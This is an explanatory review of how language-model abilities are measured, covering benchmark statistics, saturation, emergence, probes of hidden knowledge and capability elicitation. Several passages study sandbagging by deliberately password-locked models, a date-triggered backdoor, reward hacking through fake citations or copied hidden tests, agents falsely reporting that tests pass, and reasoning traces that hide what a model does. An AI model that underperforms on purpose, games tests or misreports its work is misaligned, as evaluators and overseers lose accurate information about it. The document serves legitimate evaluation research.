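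Many benchmarks contain many items that add little information about a model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on three safety benchmarks, a small minority of items provided most of the information about a typical model. On a fourth, SimpleSafety, the information was spread more evenly, and choosing items adaptively helped less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten well-chosen items to recover a model's full score on several benchmarks.

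Estimates of how well an item discriminates between stronger and weaker models are unreliable when few models have been tested. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating items of one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of items seemed to carry almost no information about the strongest and weakest models, but that much of this apparent lack of information came from treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact.

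Ability in this sense differs from the percentage of correct answers. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. In the two-parameter form, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items a model passed. Suppose a test has five items with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. A model that passes only the first five gets a sum of 10, and one that passes only the other five gets 2.5, although both score 50%.

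Giving less weight to items with low discrimination is often sensible, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many of them had wrong answer keys. But an item can also have low discrimination because it tests a different ability from the rest. For a buyer whose work consists of tasks that need that ability, the plain percentage of correct answers would be a better guide.

### After the best models all pass

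A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use this definition and find that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks are saturated. They call a benchmark "stagnated" when the top models are equally hard to distinguish but may still have room to improve.

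Their measure compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error of that gap. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if a benchmark with *n* items had only √*n*. Suppose the top model scores 95% on 400 items and the fifth scores 93% (again, the figures are invented). Treating the 400 items as 20 gives a saturation index of 0.93 out of 1, which counts as very high. Using all 400 gives 0.24, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The figure of nearly half is therefore much less secure than the finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated.

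They also found that keeping the test items private made little difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

If all the top models pass an item, the passes can't show which model is best, but the transcripts might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this for two periods, late 2025 and early 2026. For each period, the researchers took eight newly released models as targets and seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models had solved it. They measured every model's ability on the remaining, harder items and tried to predict the targets' abilities from transcripts of the saturated ones. They used only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so that the predictions couldn't rely on correctness.

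In the most successful method, pairwise judging, a language model compares two correct transcripts for the same task and judges which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the first transcript. The researchers know the reference models' abilities, so they can measure how often the judge picks the more capable one for a given gap in ability. They use that relationship to convert the judge's choices about a target model into an estimate of its ability.

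The baseline gives every target the average ability of the references, since a perfect record on saturated items provides no reason to estimate any other value. The table shows each method's mean squared error (lower is better).

| Method | Coding | Cyber | Maths | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Surface features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
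| Rating one transcript at a time | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Text embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

Estimates of a model's ability from pairwise judging were typically off by about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. Estimates from surface features, such as transcript length and how often the model hedged, had a lower average error than the baseline, but the improvement was not statistically significant overall. The improvements from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, and from single ratings were not significant either. The judges therefore seem to have used something beyond length and style.

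The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. In coding, the models' average ability rose by about one unit each half-year. A baseline that included this rise would have had perhaps half the error, though still several times the judges' error.

The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts are long and record many actions. It also shrank under a stricter definition of saturation. The looser definition included items that the three strongest reference models had solved but weaker models could still fail. When the researchers used only items that every model in the period had solved, the judges' error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%, and in science it was higher than the baseline's. This stricter condition most resembles a benchmark that has become useless for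 comparing models.

Pairwise judging failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by two to three units. Hiding the reasoning traces only cut the squared error roughly in half. An evaluator using this method to watch for dangerous abilities would have got the worst estimates when ability was rising fastest.

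In one published example, the judge preferred the stronger model's answer to a quantum mechanics question, whichever answer came first, because it derived a result that the weaker model had only recalled. The derivation contained an error, which the judge never mentioned. If judges favour answers that look thorough, a developer could train a model to write that way and raise its estimated ability without making it more capable.

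### How the scoring rule can create or erase a jump

How answers are scored also affects how progress appears from one model to the next. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which seemed to be missing in smaller models and to appear suddenly above a certain size. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and got smooth curves.

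Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a perfect answer, so the expected score is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Tokens right | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises almost evenly, while the right column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A tester who saw only exact matches would conclude that the models with 50% and 60% in the left column had no ability, and would not expect the later rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, in general, a benchmark that reports only whether a hidden, gradually changing score has passed a threshold can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

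A small rise in a score can also hide a large practical improvement. Suppose one model, when asked for a function that computes a median, always gets one token out of 100 wrong and the function crashes, while the next model gets every token right. The share of correct tokens rises from 99% to 100%, but the share of working functions rises from zero to 100%. A programmer needs the second figure, so exact-match scoring is a legitimate choice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not object to such measures. They argued that the change becomes more predictable under a continuous measure.

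Later experiments found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on the MMLU and C-Eval benchmarks throughout pre-training. They compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly only after the models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level.

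*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. When adding numbers longer than those in training, the networks fell into separate clusters of better and worse results. The clusters remained when exact match was replaced with a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token. If large models behave the same way, someone who trains only one model of each size could see a jump in performance partly because the larger model happened to land in the better cluster.

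*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reanalysis of thousands of models on twelve leaderboard benchmarks. None of the benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is weaker evidence against sudden jumps in capability than it seems, because the average over hundreds of items will rise smoothly even if each item flips suddenly from failure to success, provided that different items flip at different model sizes.

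The scoring rule thus explains some of the reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. A tester can at least score the same outputs both ways. If only the exact-match curve jumps, the ability was probably growing before the jump.

### What an average hides

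An overall score can change for reasons unrelated to the ability in the benchmark's name. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* gives an example from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After further training, a model's score fell by 47% in relative terms, to 25, although the model improved on nearly every other benchmark. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training code had stopped it from learning when to end a text. After they fixed the fault, without changing the training data, the score rose to 66, well above its original level.

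Averages can also combine tendencies that work against each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks, which measure propensities more than capabilities, and found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They interpret these three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so higher scores on one benchmark went with lower scores on another. If a model went from 60% to 80% on refusing harmful requests and from 80% to 60% on answering harmless ones, its average would stay at 70%, although its users would notice a large change.

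A benchmark's name is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the same analysis grouped it with a test of truthfulness rather than with the other refusal tests.

Item response theory doesn't solve this problem if it gives each model a single ability. The two-parameter form implies that a model with higher ability is more likely to pass every item, but one model can be better than another at algebra and worse at history. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving every model and item a position on a map. A model is more likely to pass items close to it than equally easy items further away, so two models with the same overall ability can have different strengths.

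All of these analyses need the result for every item, and most need results from many models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish such data. Outsiders could then check whether a benchmark's items measure one ability or partly reflect answer formats and leaked questions.

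## What reasoning traces, probabilities and internal states add

Item-level results show more than an average, but each one is usually still the score for one final answer. The table lists the final answer alongside the other pathways, roughly in order of depth.

| Pathway | What it can add | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether this run succeeded | Any user |
| Many sampled answers | How often runs succeed, and what the model answers otherwise | Any user who can pay for repeated runs |
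| Token probabilities | How likely an answer is, even if it never turns up in a sample | Anyone with the weights, and some providers' customers to a limited extent |
| Reasoning trace | Steps the model wrote down on the way | The developer; outsiders often get a summary or nothing |
| Logged actions | What the system did to files, programs and websites | Whoever runs the harness |
| Activations | Information that never reached the text | Anyone with the weights |

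The order is only approximate. A network computes its token probabilities from its activations, so by the data-processing inequality the activations hold at least as much information about the right answer as the probabilities do. But a log of actions can contain information from outside the network, such as an error message from a program it ran.

### Many answers instead of one

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how often it answers correctly, but the results can overstate or understate what it knows. A model that names a different author each time may eventually name the right one by luck, and the sample doesn't show whether the model can tell that answer from the others. A right answer that never appears may just be rare. By the formula for repeated attempts, an answer with probability *p* has less than a 5% chance of never appearing in *n* independent runs if *p* is more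 than about 3/*n*. After 128 samples without the right answer, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that its probability is below 2.3%, and after 1,000, below 0.3%.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that training can recover some of these rare answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering factual questions correctly without any written reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in training, so the models couldn't pass by memorising the rewarded answers. Of the test questions that the models had originally got wrong, training fixed about 84% when the right answer had made up more than half of 128 earlier samples, and about 52% when it had appeared 9 to 16 times. When it had never appeared, training still fixed 6–13%.

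Some of that last group may be better guesses rather than recovered facts. But the answers that training made reliable had usually already appeared at least once in 256 samples from the original models, so training seems mostly to have made rare answers common.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities let an evaluator measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Hu and Levy made an early argument in 2023 for using them instead of asking the model. One of their tests used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Asking the model and reading its probabilities gave different results, and the gap generally grew as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. There would have been no gap if the model could report its own expectations perfectly. Access to token probabilities was already shrinking.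 OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted the paper.

A later experiment shows that a model's probabilities can contain a distinction that its answers lack. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single edit that made them false or unsupported. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

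The researchers then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin about 89% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC, and chance would give 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that valid conclusions have margins of around 6 and invalid ones around 3. Both are above zero, so software that picks the more likely word always picks YES, but a cut-off at 4.5 would separate them. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off, using a value estimated from other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, so an evaluator without access to the probabilities could also have found this ability.

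A larger model from the same family had a different problem. When it could reply freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy was 85%. When the researchers compared only its probabilities for the two words, its accuracy was 94%.

Probabilities can also mislead, because they measure how likely a model is to produce a text, and it may be more likely to produce a common mistake than the truth. The model also divides an answer's probability among different wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Long answers get low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

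### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can show whether a model's reasoning covered even-length lists before it wrote its median function. The function and its probability would not show this. Writing the trace can also change which questions the model can answer.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Most of the factual questions required only one fact and no deduction. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once in up to 100 samples. The share of such questions nearly doubled for one model on one question set.

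They then replaced the trace of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. Since the filler was the same for every question, the computation that improved the answers must have happened in the activations, which a reader of the trace could not see.

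The content of a trace also matters. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and on one set of questions it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens. The researchers also extracted the facts from the model's real traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a short list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. Traces with false facts were also much more likely to end in a wrong answer, so an evaluator can learn something about the answer by checking the facts in a trace.

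It is harder to learn from a trace why the model gave its answer. Hu and Levy cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that models' written explanations can systematically misrepresent the real causes of their predictions. For example, if the layout of a prompt makes a model favour option A, the model may justify option A on other grounds in its trace. The model may also have carried out steps that the trace omits, or written steps that had no effect on the answer.

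This problem may not shrink as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an overseer was less able to tell what the model was doing from evidence such as its reasoning trace. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method of reading traces will work as well on a new model as on the previous one.

### Logged actions

A log of a system's actions is better evidence of what the system did than its own description. Van Duijn and colleagues note that what models write sometimes fits poorly with what they do as agents, a mismatch they call the knowing-doing gap. If an agent reports in its final message that all tests pass but the log contains no test run, the evaluator knows the claim has no basis.

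The log doesn't show why the system acted. Suppose an agent opens the file of hidden tests and then submits a correct function. It may have copied the expected results, or it may have opened the file while listing the folder and didn't use it. The code might show which happened, for example if it returns the expected results without calculating them. A log also records only what passes through the harness, and the system may have been able to take actions that it didn't take.

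### Facts a model can rank but not produce

Activations can contain information that doesn't appear in any of the other pathways. The best-known test of this for facts is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They don't define knowledge as giving the right answer. Instead, they take many plausible answers to a question, score each one, and check whether the correct answers score higher than the incorrect ones:

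$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

A *K* of 1 means that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

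The study used three external scores. One was the probability that the model would generate the answer *a* to the question *q*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Another was the same probability adjusted for length. The last, called P(True), was the probability the model gave to the option "correct" when the researchers asked it whether a proposed answer was correct.

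The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researchers recorded the activations while the model processed a question together with an answer, and trained the probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The training set had 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, about facts that were not in the test. The researchers chose questions that the model normally got right, because otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can't answer instead of telling right answers from wrong ones.

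The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers.

One question to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58.

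| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

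Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, even though Gemma would usually answer "BMW" and didn't produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 samples. This result is only about ranking, because none of the probe's scores reaches 0.5, so as a yes-or-no test it would have rejected every answer.

Across all three models and four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score. The average relative gap was 40%, as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

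P(True) was the best external score in every case. Hu and Levy found that measuring probabilities directly was generally at least as good as asking the model, but here the models ranked facts better when researchers asked them about each answer. The two results are compatible because P(True) is also a probability and because judging an answer is a different task from producing it.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe that had only learned to detect likely answers would not have ranked these first, since the model was extremely unlikely to give them. The probe could have learned only that from its training data, where the right answers were also the model's most likely ones.

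These facts are of little practical use if the model never outputs them. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer. The ranking is also produced by the model and the probe together. Whether the model can answer such questions by itself depends on whether it would give the answers under other conditions.

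### Whether reasoning recovers hidden facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for a similar gap in 13 models using only the models' answers, so they could include closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counts as encoding a fact if it can fill in the missing part when given the passage that comes before it. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four separate questions, here two about the club and two about the band.

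GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. When models could not produce the right answer to a reversed question, they often picked it from a multiple-choice list. This fits the finding in *Inside-Out* that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from their definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model had a hypothetical 90% chance of passing each of these six tests, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%.

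The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had stored the facts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If reasoning mostly helped the models guess, it should have mattered less whether they had encoded a fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also have less related material to reason from, but their questions didn't require a chain of deductions.

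Neither this study nor *Thinking to Recall* tested whether reasoning recovers facts that a probe ranks first but the model never produces. *Thinking to Recall* comes closest, since it included the same four kinds of question as *Inside-Out*, but it used newer models and measured what they produced, not how a probe ranked the answers. Reasoning would probably recover some of the hidden facts in *Inside-Out*, but how many is unknown.

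### Whether a probe reads the model or learns the task

The main objection to probes is that they are themselves trained. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict the sums of pairs of two-digit numbers from a network's activations. The activations may hold only the digits, but a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add them and predict the sums correctly even though the network never adds. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the further problem that a network may contain information without using it.

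Using a simple probe and testing it on new material reduces the risk that the probe itself has learned the task. The probe in *Inside-Out* was linear, so it could only add up weighted activations, and its training covered none of the facts in the test. Who wrote a book doesn't follow from a general rule, as the answer to a sum does, so a probe can't learn it by training on other books. The probe could still pick up clues in the wording, such as a company's name resembling the name of its product.

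Researchers can rule out such clues by testing how well a classifier does with the text alone. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.76 for a measure of word overlap and 0.64 for a separate text model. This is good evidence that the small model had computed something beyond these text cues. But in the more common experiment, models generate their own answers and a probe predicts which are correct. There, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness on new data as well as a probe did, or better.

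Another control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions are hard for all of them. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The study tested predictions of whether a model will succeed, not of which answer is right, but it shows that little of a probe's success may be specific to the model under test.

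Difficulty is not always the explanation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe distinguished invented citations from real ones with an AUC of 0.89, while a probe for question difficulty reached 0.52, close to chance.

The same study shows how narrow a successful probe can be. A probe trained on general true and false statements had an AUC of 0.43 on the citations, which is worse than guessing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes for correct answers don't transfer reliably between tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had more success with short questions and simple logical changes to a statement, but didn't test whether models use the signal the probes detect.

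A probe may also detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a false answer comes from a strong association in the training data, the activations look much like those for a true answer. A probe that detects other errors could therefore miss these.

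Villuri and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output probabilities and can be found without a probe. In their experiment, the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's for the smallest model, but only 0.008 higher for a model with eight billion parameters. A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which moving the cut-off doesn't change. *Inside-Out* also compared its probe with P(True), which is similar to the margin. The remaining disagreement may come from the tasks, since one study tested logic and the other obscure facts, or from clues in the wording of the answers.

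None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to alter the activations. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. A probe might find the model's representation of where Maxi believes the chocolate is. If researchers then change that representation from blue to green and the model answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps to cause the answer. Such experiments have worked in a few cases. For example, when researchers edited a network's representation of a game board, the network's moves changed. There is almost no evidence of this kind for agents working on a task.

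A successful intervention can make a model seem more capable than it is. If researchers push the model's activations towards "Volvo Buses" and it then writes "Volvo Buses", they may have supplied the answer, as if they had put it in the prompt. The evidence would be stronger if one fixed change, chosen without using the test questions, made the model answer many of them correctly.

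## Methods for drawing out a capability

Any elicitation method strong enough to reveal a hidden ability may also supply one the model lacked, whether or not the method changes the model's activations. Evaluators still need such methods, because a plain test can miss much of what a model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as multiplying their training compute by five to twenty.

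### What each method changes

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. The evaluator can explain the task better, ask the model to show its working, or give a few solved examples before the question. In another technique, called prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "The correct answer is", and the model continues from there.

A prompt that raises one model's score can lower another's. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave several models a reason to answer questions wrongly and then tried to undo the effect. Including five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

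If a model refuses a task, the evaluator can switch to a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow even harmful instructions. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of good practices, recommends giving outside evaluators at least this version, without the filters that a product would have. The same helpful-only model can be used in many tests, which Redwood Research considers its main convenience. This method works well against behaviors that appear across tasks, such as a general aversion to harmful ones, because they will come up during training and be removed. A behavior confined to the tasks in the evaluation may never come up in training, in which case the model will still have it.

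Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this method failed. They took models that did badly on certain tests without ever refusing to answer, and trained them to comply with harmful requests. The models then refused almost no harmful requests, but their scores on most tests got worse. Earlier researchers had succeeded with such training, but often used examples much closer to the test questions.

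Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. A common recipe is to record the activations at one layer for two sets of prompts, for example with correct and incorrect answers, and subtract one average from the other. The evaluator then adds the difference *v* to the activations *h* for each new question:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, the push has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

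Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The evaluator collects demonstrations, each consisting of a question *q* and a good answer *a*, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log P(a \mid q)$$

This makes the demonstrated answers more probable. The evaluator hopes that the model will then also do better on questions that nobody demonstrated.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a simple form called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts before starting the next round.

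This method can only reinforce a good answer that turns up at least once. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, a round of 640 attempts will almost certainly contain a good answer. If the chance is one in 10,000, only about 6% of rounds will contain one, and the model will learn nothing useful from most rounds. Yang and colleagues' experiment with factual questions fits this pattern, since most of the answers that training made reliable had already appeared among 256 samples.

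### Why researchers hide abilities on purpose

To judge a method for drawing out a capability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they have already measured. If an evaluator fine-tunes an ordinary model and its score stays at 30%, either the method failed or the model had no hidden ability to draw out. If the score rises to 70%, the evaluator still doesn't know whether a better method would have reached 90%.

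Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to answer in two ways. They took a strong model and a weak one, and trained a third to imitate the strong one if the prompt contained a password and the weak one if it didn't:

$$\text{answer to } x \;\sim\; \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{strong}}(x) & \text{with the password} \\ \pi^{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{without it} \end{cases}$$

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt includes a password. Researchers try to raise its score without the password to the score it gets with the password. In the coding experiment, the locked model had about seven billion parameters, but without the password it wrote code like a much weaker model with one billion.

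These models were small by today's standards, but the 2024 results shaped later work. On coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer provides much less information to train on than a page of worked code.

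The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a mediocre model, it outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many answers they added. They pointed out that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

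Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in criticising faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, where imitating the weak model rarely produced a correct solution.

### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on models locked by circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking trains a model so that its activations on locked questions move away from those that would lead to a good answer. This makes the ability harder to recover, because the model no longer has a weak but sensible answer to build on.

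On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. An earlier workshop version of *The Elicitation Game* reported that steering worked on multiple-choice questions too, so its failure here may depend on details of the experiment. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* concludes that evaluators should use fine-tuning if they can.

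Niyigaba and colleagues later tested both kinds of lock on versions of Mistral, and their results suggest that this advice is too simple. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five trials for every method that alters the weights or trains new parameters.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
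| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that stopped working with the heads they usually work with when the model underperformed, and trained small adjustments to those heads only.

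On the password-locked models, full fine-tuning recovered far less than five solved examples did, and its results were erratic, with a standard deviation of 17 points on the base model. This is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues, who also found that fine-tuning was slow to remove multiple-choice locks. An evaluator with few demonstrations could therefore fine-tune a model, see a poor score and wrongly conclude that the ability was missing. The choice of prompt mattered just as much. On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling reached 60.8% and solved examples only 26.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. Trying several methods and keeping the highest score is safer than trusting any one of them.

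### Whether real abilities hide in the same way

Some naturally occurring cases resemble password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that certain models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A few words in the prompt changed the quality of the answers, much as a password does in a locked model.

An ability that researchers have deliberately hidden is probably easier to draw out than most that are hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the task well, and only then hid the ability. A model that has never combined its skills in the way a task requires has no such complete ability to draw out. They also trained the weak behaviour to imitate the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some decent attempts to build on.

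Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock is easier to remove when it is added late in training. They trained tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the task first and were locked afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters and were trained on a toy task.

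Redwood Research gives a reason to expect the results to carry over. If a model does badly only because of some simple condition, such as a habit of failing on certain questions, then training can reduce the loss by removing that condition, whatever caused it. Researchers could test this by trying many kinds of lock. But such experiments can only cover abilities that researchers already know how to bring out, because they can't deliberately hide any others and they need the password score as a target.

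A method that fails to draw out a capability that is easy to unlock will usually be a poor choice for harder cases. Prompting is an exception. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to keep giving weak answers even after a prompt with a correct example, so a prompt that failed on this model might still have worked on an ordinary one.

### Drawing out or teaching

Nearly any large model can learn nearly any narrow task with enough fine-tuning. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully only when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. If a newer model succeeded after training on that exact task, its success would therefore be no evidence that it could do the task before the training.

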